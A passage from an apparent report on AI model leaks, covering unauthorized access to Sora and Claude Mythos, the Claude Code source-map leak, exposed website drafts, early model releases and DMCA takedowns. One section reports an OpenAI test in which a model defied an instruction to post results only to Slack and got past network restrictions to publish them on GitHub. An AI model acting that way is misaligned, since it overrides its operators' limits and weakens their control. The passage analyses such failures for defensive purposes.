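David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each person added made a leak more likely. The same reasoning applies to copies of weights. But Lindner's estimate covered only people at the approved companies, and the leak reportedly went through a contractor's worker. A developer estimating how many people could leak its model has to count everyone who has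 access to it for any purpose, including those who helped build it.

Lindner also concluded that if a random forum had got in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this guess, but a spy would not have revealed their access by giving a journalist a demonstration.

### Why the more dangerous leak lasted longer

The PR Puppets were protesting, so they needed publicity. They published a letter, which several of them signed by name, and OpenAI could read about the leak as soon as everyone else. A group that only wants to try an unreleased model has reason to keep quiet, since publicity will end its access. Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests that it learned of the group from Bloomberg's reporting and had not detected the access on its own.

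This explains most of the difference in how long the two leaks lasted. Strangers used Sora for about three hours, whereas the forum's members reportedly had Mythos for at least 14 days and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, still had it when Bloomberg published its report. These durations are not a fair comparison of how quickly the two companies revoked access, because OpenAI was reacting to a public announcement. Anthropic did not know about the leak for most of the 14 days, and being able to revoke a token in seconds was of little use until it did.

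Sora was also a much safer model to lose control of than Claude Mythos. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'*, OpenAI had restricted access partly to make sure Sora could not produce misinformation, illegal content or videos of real people. Digital Trends reported that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, had named impersonation among the problems delaying the release. A fake clip of a politician can do damage, but 217 short videos, most of them probably watermarked, were unlikely to do much.

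The Next Web reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities during Anthropic's tests, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Anthropic engineers without formal security training had asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning. An exploit someone obtained on April 8 would have kept working on any computer whose software still had the flaw.

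Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and Lindner was unsure how much of the danger was real. Anthropic benefits if customers believe its model is uniquely powerful, so neither company is a neutral judge. Better evidence comes from Mozilla, which said it had used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. This supports Anthropic's claim about the model's ability to find flaws, but it is weaker evidence of how easily a curious amateur could have exploited them.

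### Choosing tokens and limits

Giving every tester the same token is simplest, but the developer then cannot tell who is misusing it or cut off one tester without cutting off the rest. Individual tokens solve both problems. Elwes wrote that the artists had decided to "burn their tokens", which suggests that OpenAI issued them separately. If hundreds of employees use one company's token, however, it is effectively shared. For a model like Mythos, the developer should require a separate account for each named employee.

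A leaked token exposes less if its permissions are narrow. If OpenAI had accepted requests only from each artist's usual network, it would probably have blocked the protest page, whose requests came from Hugging Face. But artists who travel or work in several studios would have had to keep asking for changes. The same restriction might not have protected Mythos, because the group reportedly went through the vendor system. It would have been better to limit each vendor account to the models that the vendor's work requires, and to test regularly whether the account can reach any others. Keeping a model's location secret is no substitute for these limits, since people familiar with a developer's habits can guess it.

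Caps on use can limit the damage from a leak that nobody has noticed yet. The artists described their access as "free and unlimited", though they may have meant only that it was generous. If OpenAI had allowed each tester 20 clips a day, the public would have used up one tester's allowance in about 17 minutes at the pace Elwes reported. But 20 testers pooling their tokens would have had 400 clips, more than visitors made in the three hours. A cap works much better against a lone leaker than against an organized group, and a tight one prevents honest testers from testing properly.

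A cap on the number of requests would probably have done little in the Mythos case, because a handful of people can use a model regularly without sending more requests than an ordinary tester. A cap on computing time might have been more useful, because an overnight search for vulnerabilities uses far more computing time than building a simple website. Glasswing partners needed long searches for their defensive work, but a contractor's account may not have, and the developer could have set a lower limit for it.

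These choices will come up more often as developers bring in outsiders earlier. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess its models during training, not just before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). A model still in training may not yet have learned to refuse dangerous requests, so preventing misuse may depend more on the limits on an evaluator's account.

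### Watching for the wrong users

A public page that shares a tester's access is easy to spot in the developer's records, because one account starts sending requests every minute or so, on unrelated subjects, from a server the tester has never used before. An automatic alarm could suspend such an account within minutes, but it would sometimes also suspend an artist who was making many requests to meet a deadline. OpenAI did not need an alarm because the leakers had publicly announced what they were doing.

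The Mythos group would have been much harder to spot by volume because it had few members. A system that looks for misuse would probably have missed them too, since they reportedly asked for ordinary things, such as simple websites. They would have been easier to find by identity. The Next Web put the number of approved organizations at only about 50, so Anthropic could in principle have checked every account that reached Mythos against a list of them from the first day. An account from a vendor with no reason to use the model would have stood out however it was used.

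Monitoring conflicts with customers' wish for privacy. A company that uses a model to search its own products for flaws does not want a record of those flaws on another company's servers. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Zero data retention generally means that the provider does not store customers' requests or the model's answers after processing them. This combination could catch a user who asks for help with an attack, but not an unapproved user who asks for something harmless. To catch the second user, a developer needs a record of which account used which model and when, which it can keep without storing the content.

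Deleting the content also means that a developer who later discovers an unauthorized user cannot read what that person asked for, and so may be unable to confirm or refute a claim of harmless curiosity. For an unreleased model with dangerous abilities, it would be reasonable to keep the requests of contractors and individual testers for a few months, even if large customers can negotiate an exemption.

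### Cutting off one tester or everyone

OpenAI suspended all its Sora testers, which was hard on the 280 or so who had done nothing wrong. It had a good reason, though it did not state one. The letter's signatories included "other anonymous Sora testers", so OpenAI could not have known at first how many people were involved. If it had revoked only the token behind the page, another member of the group could have supplied a new one within minutes. The other testers lost very little, since few of them can have urgently needed an experimental video generator.

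The balance would be different for Project Glasswing, because suspending all access to Mythos would have interrupted organizations that were using it to repair widely used software, and attackers might have benefited from the delay. If the unauthorized access was confined to one vendor's environment, closing only that environment would have made more sense. If Anthropic could not tell how far the access had spread, it would have been safer to suspend everyone briefly and then issue new tokens to one organization at a time.

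A developer has to prepare for this before it lends access. It can group accounts by vendor, partner and type of work, so that it can close one group without the others, and it can decide who may order a general suspension at night or on a weekend. It should also warn testers that it may cut them off without notice, because they will resent a cutoff less if they have agreed to that condition.

### Giving testers less reason to protest

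Confidentiality terms and the threat of losing access did not deter the PR Puppets. According to Elwes, they knowingly gave up Sora and any future OpenAI programs. Such threats work only on people who value their access more than what they hope to gain by breaking the rules. Better methods of tracing leakers would also not have deterred the artists who signed their names.

OpenAI would probably have lost less by dealing with the grievances first. It could have paid for the testing it wanted and given the artists a way to complain and get an answer. It could also have let them criticize Sora publicly while still restricting the release of clips. Freedom to criticize matters most for the testers OpenAI called red teamers, people who deliberately look for a system's faults. A company that asks people to find faults and also controls what they may show others should expect some of them to feel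 used.

No one can know whether any of this would have prevented the protest. Elwes also objected to OpenAI's use of artists' copyrighted work, and asked why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off-limits to artists if theirs was not off-limits to OpenAI. Paying testers would not have settled that dispute. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users* (2024) connected the protest with the strikes by Hollywood writers and performers, which were partly over AI, and predicted that the tension would grow. Artists recruited to test a video generator come from a profession already in dispute with the AI industry.

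A developer could make a protest less likely by inviting only enthusiasts, but they may also be slower to notice a model's flaws or less willing to mention them. It seems better to invite some critics, treat them well, and limit their access tokens in case one of them shares access anyway. Good treatment would have made no obvious difference to the Mythos group, whose members had no reported grievance against Anthropic and wanted only to see the model.

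## Checking packages, websites and models before they are published

A developer can choose its testers carefully, limit what their accounts can reach, and still publish something private by mistake. A simple check before publication could have caught both of Anthropic's March 2026 mistakes, the open website files and the Claude Code package. A **release gate** is a check that a package, page or model must pass before anyone can publish it. The right checks depend on how private material gets into public products, and Claude Code is the best-documented example of this.

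### How Claude Code reaches its users

Claude Code is a command-line tool, which people operate by typing instructions in a text window. Anthropic writes it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript in which programmers also declare what kind of data each variable holds. The source code consists of many files with descriptive names and comments that explain what the code is for.

Before a release, a program called a bundler merges these files into JavaScript that users' computers can run, and compresses the result by deleting comments and line breaks and shortening names. For example, `function isOverLimit(used, limit) { return used > limit }` might become `function a(b,c){return b>c}`. Both versions run the same way, but someone who reads the short one can tell only that it compares two numbers, not that it checks whether use exceeds a limit. According to *Claude Code Leak*, an online article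 about the episode, the compressed program file in Claude Code's package is about 13 MB.

The developer then publishes the program as a package on the npm registry, a public library from which programmers install JavaScript software. The publishing command packs files from the project's folder into one archive and uploads it under a version number. The developer can list files to leave out in a file named `.npmignore`, or files to include in the `files` field of the settings file `package.json`. The command normally uploads anything that these settings don't exclude, and anyone can download and unpack the archive.

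A source map reverses much of the compression. When a compressed program crashes, the error message may give a position such as line 1, character 48,210, which is of little use to the programmer. The map links each position to a line in one of the original files and restores the original names. It can also contain the complete text of those files so that a debugging tool can display them. This helps the company's programmers, but anyone who finds the map in a public package can read what the bundler was supposed to remove.

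### Version 2.1.88

Anthropic's changelog lists version 2.1.88 of Claude Code under March 30, 2026, according to the security company SOCRadar. The package contained a 59.8 MB source map (AkitaOnRails, *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside*, 2026). CodePawl's *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* gives the size as 57 MB, probably because it uses binary megabytes, 57 of which are 59.8 million bytes. After Shou's discovery, people who followed the map recovered 1,906 source files (NDTV, *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*), which contained more than 512,000 lines in total.

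Reports differ on where the readable code was. CodePawl wrote that the map contained it. InfoQ and Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reported that the map pointed to a zip archive in Anthropic's cloud storage, which anyone could download. Both accounts may be true. If only the map contained the code, withdrawing the package stopped further downloads from Anthropic. If the archive was public too, Anthropic had also misconfigured its storage, and the code remained available there until Anthropic closed the archive. A developer that finds a stray source map should therefore check every address in it.

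The likely cause was an ordinary configuration mistake. Claude Code uses the software toolkit Bun, whose bundler generates source maps unless the developer turns them off, according to InfoQ and BeyondMachines' *Anthropic's Claude Code Source Code Leaked Through npm Registry Misconfiguration*. Nothing in the package's settings excluded the map. Anthropic said only that human error had caused a packaging problem, and Boris Cherny, an engineer on Claude Code, confirmed that a developer had made a mistake, according to Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*.

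Roy Paz, who reviewed the leak for Fortune, thought somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, the staff followed the normal procedure and it still let a 59.8 MB debugging file through. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* listed four easy precautions: excluding map files from the package, disabling source maps in production, making the automated build reject any package that contains a map file, and having a person check the package before publishing. The article claimed that Anthropic had skipped all four, but an outsider could hardly know that, since a reviewer may have looked at the package and overlooked the file.

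### What the code revealed

The source code showed how Anthropic had built the software around the model. It included Claude Code's standing instructions to the model, around 40 tools with rules about when each needs the user's permission, and the methods for managing memory and coordinating several agents at once. The Hacker News also reported that Claude Code adds fake tool definitions to its requests to spoil the data of anyone who tries to train a competing model on its outputs.

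Some of the code was for features that Anthropic had not released. One, KAIROS, would let Claude Code keep working in the background while its user was away, and another would send long planning tasks to remote servers. Axios reported that the code contained dozens of switches for features that appeared to be finished, as well as internal data on how models performed. The code also included codenames for models, including Capybara, which had already appeared in the drafts that leaked from Anthropic's website.

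Observers quoted by InfoQ were amused by a component named "Undercover Mode", which instructs Claude Code not to mention internal codenames or unreleased version numbers when it contributes to public software projects. Anthropic had evidently foreseen that its model might reveal such names, but a packaging error published them along with the component meant to prevent this.

Nolan reported that the leak did not include the model weights, and Anthropic said it included no sensitive customer data. Some of the larger figures reported about the code may be unreliable. InfoQ and BeyondMachines both said the component that handles requests to the model had about 46,000 lines. CodePawl listed the file `QueryEngine.ts` at "46K", next to other figures that look like file sizes. If these are kilobytes, the file has somewhere over a thousand lines, and later writers may have mistaken kilobytes for thousands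 of lines.

It is debatable how much the leak added to what outsiders could already learn. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said anyone who really wanted the code already had it, because every copy of the tool contained the compressed program, including the model's instructions in plain text. Some evidence supports this. Zechner (2025), in *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, described reformatting the compressed code and changing how his copy behaved, half a year before the leak. Axios, citing TechCrunch, reported that other developers had also reverse-engineered the tool and that Anthropic had sent a takedown notice in response.

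Readable source lets a competitor study the whole design in an afternoon or two, whereas patient work on compressed code answers particular questions. SOCRadar similarly said that source maps reduce the time and effort needed for analysis. Axios thought the real novelty was the view of Anthropic's plans, which seems right for competitors. For attackers, seeing where Claude Code has defenses against prompt injection may matter more. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page for the model to follow.

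### Two earlier exposures, or one

Several outlets linked the 2026 leak to the February 2025 exposure that Nolan reported. Axios called the 2026 leak the second in just over a year. NDTV, relying on the technology platform Odaily, attributed the 2025 exposure to the same cause and said that Anthropic had withdrawn the old version and deleted the map. CodePawl added that someone recovered the map from a text editor's undo history after Anthropic had taken it down. These accounts may share an origin, and none quotes Anthropic about the earlier episode, but they are consistent and specific enough to believe.

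The evidence for a third exposure is much weaker. InfoQ wrote that the 2026 leak was "reportedly the third instance", and CodePawl called it at least the third. Noqta, a technology site, names two versions from 2025 that contained source maps, 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, but calls the 2026 leak the second. The counts may differ because some reports count each affected version, which gives three, while others treat the 2025 versions as one episode, which gives two. The 2025 versions would be separate mistakes if Anthropic had corrected the first before publishing the other, but the reports do not establish that it had.

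Zechner found only compressed code in the package he examined, which suggests that Claude Code's releases did not regularly include source maps in September 2025. Some other version could still have exposed them briefly. The evidence therefore supports two episodes about thirteen months apart, and a third is possible but unproven.

The 2026 leak is harder to excuse because Anthropic had known since February 2025 that its packaging could publish a source map. Whatever it changed after the first leak did not prevent the second. Deleting the file and correcting one setting solves the problem only until somebody rewrites the configuration or adopts another build tool. A check that blocks publication if the finished package contains a source map would still work after such changes, because it does not depend on how the file got there.

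### The drafts about Claude Mythos

Anthropic's website had exposed the Mythos drafts a few days earlier in an even simpler way. A content management system is the software a company's staff use to write and publish web pages. Anthropic's system kept published and unpublished files in the same store, and anyone who knew how to request them could get either without logging in, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026). Every file was public unless the person uploading it marked it as private.

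Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, found the material separately. Pauwels, whom Fortune had asked to assess it, counted nearly 3,000 files. The company stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents after Fortune alerted it on March 26.

Most of the files were leftovers such as banners and logos. The most newsworthy was the Mythos announcement, which had headings and a publication date. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions, one of which replaced "Claude Mythos" with "Capybara" in the title and text but not in the subtitle.

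The draft placed the model in a new class above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest, and said that it was expensive to run. Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026) reports that the draft also warned that models like it would soon exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic therefore planned to give defenders early access first, much as it did in Project Glasswing less than two weeks later. So readers of the draft mostly learned early what Anthropic was about to announce.

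Other files were never meant to be published. The title of one image described an employee's parental leave. A PDF described a private retreat for chief executives of European companies at a country house hotel in England. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, planned to attend. The PDF did not name the other guests, but a document about where prominent people will gather could be more useful to somebody with bad intentions than a draft press release.

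Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools had nothing to do with it. It added that the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, customer data or security architecture. "Human error" is a fair but incomplete explanation, because the default setting made errors very likely. Someone who remembers to mark files as private 99 times out of 100 will still leave about 30 of every 3,000 files public.

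Apple has made the same kinds of mistake. In 2018, it revealed the names of new iPhones in a publicly readable index of its website hours before the launch. In late 2025, it left debugging files active on its redesigned App Store site, so anyone with a browser could read the site's code. Nolan also pointed out that AI coding tools now make exposed files easier to find, since they can write programs that search large collections and guess naming patterns.

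### Models that went out too early

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a language model whose weights anyone could download, and withdrew it within hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), relaying a report by The Information, dated the release to Tuesday, April 16. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, dated the announcement to Monday. The time difference between Beijing and the United States may explain the discrepancy.

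In a post of April 16, which Android Authority reproduced in *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), the team apologized and said it had "accidentally missed" a required item, toxicity testing. It explained that it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new release process, and said it was completing the test quickly. An employee told The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication and tested whether models could do harmful things such as create violent or disturbing content.

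Microsoft withdrew the model too late to recall it. Several people had already downloaded it and put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. OctoAI had begun offering the model to its customers almost as soon as it appeared.

The team's candid explanation suggests that Microsoft's safety requirement depended on researchers remembering it. If the publishing system had blocked uploads that lacked the board's approval, a team that did not know the new process would have asked why its upload failed. Instead, the team could put the model on the internet without the board's knowledge.

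For about two hours on Friday, November 1, 2024, ChatGPT users could apparently reach the full version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 by altering a web address. OpenAI had released only a preview of the model. The company told Tom's Guide, for *OpenAI's o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild*, that it had been "preparing limited external access to the OpenAI o1 model and ran into an issue", which it had since fixed. Tangermann received the same statement for *OpenAI Accidentally Leaked Its Upcoming o1 Model*. The statement confirms a fault in preparing access to o1, but not that users reached the finished model.

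There is also no good evidence that OpenAI had skipped a safety test. OpenAI (2024) dated its safety report on o1 December 5, almost five weeks after the exposure, and stated in it that the company could deploy only models whose risk was rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. But the report's date does not show when the tests ended, and OpenAI was about to admit outside users, so it may well have finished many of them. OpenAI also kept the weights on its own servers throughout.

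Skipping a safety test is a more serious failure than spoiling an announcement, even though in both cases the company publishes something early and then withdraws it. When the Mythos drafts leaked, Anthropic lost control of the timing, but it knew what readers could learn from them and intended to publish most of it soon. When Microsoft released WizardLM-2, it had not established whether the model would do things that Microsoft's rules were meant to prevent, and by the time it could find out, people outside the company had the weights.

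The test might well have found nothing alarming. The version that OctoAI hosted was an adaptation of Mixtral-8x22B, an openly available model from Mistral, so many of its abilities were already publicly available. But without a test result, the developer could not tell users what to watch for or judge how much effort to put into removing the copies. After a release like this, a developer should finish the test even if it has withdrawn the model, and send the results to any company still running it.

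### Agents that publish by themselves

AI agents can also publish private work without anyone deciding to release it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model looked for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps for a public benchmark. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub, getting past restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries credited the method.

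Coding agents at many other companies have published screenshots. In September, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations in public GitHub repositories, including a utility's billing records and pictures of unreleased features. The agents had uploaded the images to show human reviewers how a change looked. In 93% of cases the images were under an employee's own username, where a search of the company's account would not find them. Glow sells security software and has not explained how it counted, as Mynavi News noted in *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), so the totals are uncertain. However, Glow did reproduce the behavior in a test with Claude Code.

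### A pre-publication checklist

A developer can guard against most of these mistakes with five checks:

1. List everything that the upload will contain. For an npm package, the command `npm pack --dry-run` prints the list without publishing anything. For a website, try to retrieve unpublished files from outside the company without logging in.
2. Compare the list with an allowed list that somebody approved in advance, and stop if it contains anything else.
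3. Stop if there is a type of file that has no place in a release, such as a source map, or if a file or the whole package is unexpectedly large.
4. Keep every upload, storage folder and new model private until somebody deliberately opens it.
5. Have a second person approve the release after seeing the list of contents and the results of all required tests.

| Case | Check most likely to have caught it | How |
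|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2025 and 2026 | Allowed list, or block on file types and sizes | The source map was not a file that users needed, and in 2026 it was far larger than the program |
| Zip archive reported in Anthropic's storage, 2026 | Private by default | The address in the map would have led to a refusal |
| Drafts about Claude Mythos | Private by default | Forgetting the setting would have left the files closed |
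| WizardLM-2 | Second approver | The approver would have asked for the missing toxicity test |
| o1 | Private by default | The server would have refused the model to every account not yet approved for it |
| OpenAI's model on GitHub | Second approver, if the model could not publish without one | The approver would have seen that the results were for Slack only |
| Coding agents' screenshots | Second approver | A person would have seen that the agent was about to create a public repository |

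A list of allowed files is better than a list of files to exclude, because it also stops files that nobody expected. It has to name individual files, however. DevOps Daily's *Claude Code Source Leaked via npm Source Maps* recommends allowing the whole folder that holds the finished program, and says that source maps will then stay out by default. That is wrong if the bundler writes the map into the same folder, as bundlers commonly do, because the package would then pass the check with the map inside.

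A size limit is cruder, but it would have worked well here. If the program file was about 13 MB, adding a 59.8 MB map made the release more than five times as large. A rule that stopped any release more than, say, 50% larger than the previous one would have caught this, provided the previous release had no map. Such a rule will sometimes stop a legitimate release because the team has added a large component, but finding that out takes only a few minutes.

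Keeping files private by default also causes errors, since staff will sometimes forget to open a file that the public should see. But these errors are much better to have, because people notice them. A missing picture on a web page is obvious, and staff will hear complaints and fix it within the hour. A draft made public by mistake looks normal to everyone in the company, and the first person to notice may be a journalist.

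Developers should use second approvers more sparingly. Anthropic seems to update Claude Code very often, judging by the version number 2.1.88, and a person who has to approve every small update will soon approve them without reading them. For frequent releases, it makes more sense to rely on automatic checks and involve a person only when a check fails or somebody wants to change the allowed list. Publishing a model's weights is rare and irreversible, so a person should always approve it, and nobody should be able to publish without that approval. Microsoft could have withheld the password for the public account until its safety board had recorded a decision, which would have prevented the WizardLM team from publishing the model by forgetting a step.

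The same applies to agents, but an agent may look for another way when a check blocks it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) quoted Glow's advice that companies can configure most agents not to work unattended, and that the security team should control this setting. Requiring a person to confirm each public upload would have stopped many of the screenshots, although someone who confirms dozens of actions a day will let a few through. Giving agents a permitted way to do the job also helps. On September 1, GitHub added an option for attaching images from the command line, according to Mynavi News, and agents can use it to show reviewers a screenshot without creating a public repository. If a model can get past the restrictions on its own network access, as OpenAI's did, the developer has to keep the publishing credentials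 where the model cannot reach them.

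## Removing leaked copies and tracing their source

Checks before publication will sometimes fail, and people a developer trusts will sometimes pass on what it gave them. The developer should first cut off access to its own copy by withdrawing the package, revoking the link or closing the storage folder. It then has to decide what to do about copies in other people's accounts. If someone else released the material, the developer also has to find out whose copy leaked. To get copies removed, developers usually send the host a **takedown notice**, a copyright demand to remove material. A fingerprint can help trace a leaked model, but only if the developer put it into the file beforehand.

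### How a takedown notice works

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects websites from liability for what their users upload, provided that they remove infringing material when its owner complains. Hosts have a strong reason to cooperate. According to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, a single claim of infringement can carry damages of up to $150,000. The procedure on GitHub has five steps:

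1. The copyright owner checks that the material is its own and that the user has no license or fair use defense.
2. It sends GitHub a notice that identifies the original work, gives the address of each copy and states under penalty of perjury that the sender may act for the owner.
3. If the owner claims a whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If the owner claims only some files, GitHub first gives the user about one business day to remove them.
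4. The user may send a counter-notice, swearing that GitHub disabled the material because of a mistake or misidentification.
5. GitHub passes the counter-notice to the owner and restores the material after 10 to 14 days, unless the owner has gone to court by then.

GitHub checks whether a takedown notice is complete but doesn't judge whether the owner's claim is valid. A developer with a doubtful claim can therefore get a copy removed within a day or so, but may have to sue to keep a determined user from putting it back.

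Most users are not determined enough to contest a takedown. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* requires those who do to give their name, address and telephone number and to accept the authority of a federal court. Somebody who posted leaked code under a pseudonym may prefer losing the repository to revealing their identity, even with a good defense. If a user doesn't file a counter-notice, that is therefore weak evidence that the copyright owner's claim was valid.

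To send a copyright takedown notice, a developer has to claim the work, so it can hardly keep refusing to say whether the leak is genuine. GitHub also publishes the notices it receives, removing personal details but leaving in repository addresses. The procedure covers only copyright. GitHub handles complaints about sensitive data separately, so a developer whose leaked code contains a password should cancel the password and then use that process.

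GitHub used to disable every fork of a repository automatically when it disabled the original. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) ended this because forks can differ significantly from the original, and required copyright owners to investigate and name each one. GitHub now makes an exception for networks of more than 100 linked repositories. It may disable the whole network if the copyright owner states that it has reviewed a representative number of forks and believes all or most of them infringe as much as the original. The two largest takedowns described below relied on this exception.

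### Why notices do not stop torrents

A takedown notice can remove only files that a host stores. A torrent's files sit on the downloaders' own computers, so no company has to store them. A developer can get a website to delete the page that links to the torrent, but the link is short enough for anyone to repost in a chat message.

The developer can also complain to the downloaders' internet providers. A provider can disconnect a customer but cannot delete a file from the customer's computer, and copyright owners have gone to court over providers' reluctance to act. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* described a case in which a jury awarded music labels about $47 million against the provider Grande Communications in late 2022, which Grande appealed. Even if a developer had the money and patience for such a lawsuit, the provider would mostly be disconnecting people who already had the weights.

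### Meta's notices over LLaMA

A takedown notice can do little once a torrent is circulating, as Meta found. On March 20, 2023, OpSec Online wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf about a single repository, llama-dl, which held Presser's script for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights. Meta (2023) accused the site of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of its property, wording broad enough to cover a script that only fetches the model. The notice also contained the sentence about a representative number of forks, and GitHub disabled a network of 403 repositories.

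Hugging Face handled a similar request more openly. In *Report*, its employee osanseviero announced on the page of a hosted LLaMA demonstration that Meta had asked for the demonstration's removal. The employee invited Meta and the page's owner to discuss the request there, "for accountability and transparency". Public discussion lets the user object without swearing a legal statement, but it also keeps the material up for longer and draws attention to it, so it would be a poor procedure for a model that was actually dangerous.

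A user affected by the GitHub notice sent a counter-notice, arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored it, and Meta apparently took no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today, summarizing a report by Business Insider. The takedown therefore briefly interrupted access to a download script, more than two weeks after the weights had become public, but could not recover any copy of the model. It may have helped show companies with lawyers that Meta had not given up its license conditions.

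### The Claude Code takedown

Anthropic first used the procedure on a small scale in March 2025, when it asked GitHub to remove a coding assistant called OpenAGI (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAGI's maker had described it as built from code extracted from the official Claude Code package, but with no login requirement. Anthropic named the repository and 11 forks. GitHub disabled 15 repositories because it also removes forks that appear while it handles a notice, if the copyright owner has named every existing fork and people are still copying the project.

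The leak of March 2026, in which a stray source map exposed Claude Code's readable source, was far larger. A post on X that purported to link to the code drew more than 30 million views, according to *Claude Code Leak*. Late on Tuesday, March 31, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice about a repository belonging to the user nirholas. The notice named nearly 100 forks, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, which drew on Ars Technica's reporting. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

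The two numbers differ because of the exception for large networks. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic had claimed that most forks infringed to the same extent as the original, and GitHub applied this claim to every linked repository. But many repositories in the network contained no leaked code. TechDefused's *Anthropic accidentally triggered GitHub takedowns* reports that, as an Anthropic spokesperson said, the repository named in the notice was connected to the same network as Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which developers may freely fork.

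Many developers therefore lost repositories unrelated to the leak. Daniel San's fork contained only documentation, examples and "skills" (instructions that teach Claude Code a particular task). Another developer, known as Theo, had only edited a skill. Anthropic's Boris Cherny wrote that the sweep "was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. Anthropic retracted the notice except for one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could then restore the rest.

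The final list covered about 1.2% of the repositories GitHub had disabled. Jenkins (2026) reports in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* that the list was narrowed within hours of the original request. The title is misleading because 8,100 was the number of repositories, not notices. Jenkins also shows that one notice often affects many repositories. In 2025, GitHub received 2,661 takedown notices affecting 47,288 repositories, an average of almost 18 per notice.

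The DMCA makes a sender liable for misrepresentations it makes knowingly, and nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic knew it was targeting forks that didn't infringe. If the sweep was a mistake, the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz went too far when he called it DMCA abuse and argued that it is not legal to demand the removal of something that doesn't infringe copyright. But the mistake was easy to avoid. If most of the network was non-infringing, as the retraction suggests, five forks picked at random would almost certainly have included a non-infringing one. A developer should take such a sample before it signs the sentence about representative forks. It should also check whether its own public repository belongs to the network, and if so, name each infringing fork and leave the sentence out.

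### The rewrite that stayed up

Before GitHub processed the takedown, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite Claude Code in another programming language, Python. The project, Claw-Code, gained 100,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) in a day, according to *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026). Jin said usage credit from xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, had "greatly helped". The project was still online at the end of April, according to Jenkins.

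Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone may write a program that does what Claude Code does, but a translation of Claude Code into Python could infringe, just as an unauthorized French translation of a novel would. Developers traditionally avoid infringement by using a **clean room**, in which one team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from the description. Reports disagree on whether Claw-Code is closer to a translation or a clean-room rewrite. Freire described it as a translation of the entire codebase, while Jenkins quoted an account of Jin rewriting the core design "from scratch". The project states that independent audits found no Anthropic source code in it, but no court has compared the two programs.

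AI makes a clean-room rewrite harder to define, because the model may have read the original code during training. The programmer Simon Willison discussed this problem in March 2026, after the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's encoding, used Claude to rewrite it. Claude had very likely seen the old version during training, though nobody could confirm it. Willison leaned toward treating the rewrite as legitimate but found the arguments on both sides credible. If Jin gave the model the leaked files, Anthropic would have a stronger argument against Claw-Code than chardet's original author has against the new chardet. Anthropic's argument would be much weaker if he gave the model only a description of how Claude Code works.

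Developers can no longer count on a takedown to remove leaked code before someone rewrites it. Translating half a million lines of code once took a team months, which gave the owner time to remove the copies the team was working from. Jin finished a first version overnight. A developer should assume that a competitor who has had readable source code for one evening has kept whatever was useful in it.

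### Whether copyright covers weights and AI-written code

Anthropic's takedown also depended on its owning a copyright in Claude Code. That ownership is not certain, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of the program and American law protects only works by human authors. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a lower court's ruling against copyright for a work that an AI system had created on its own.

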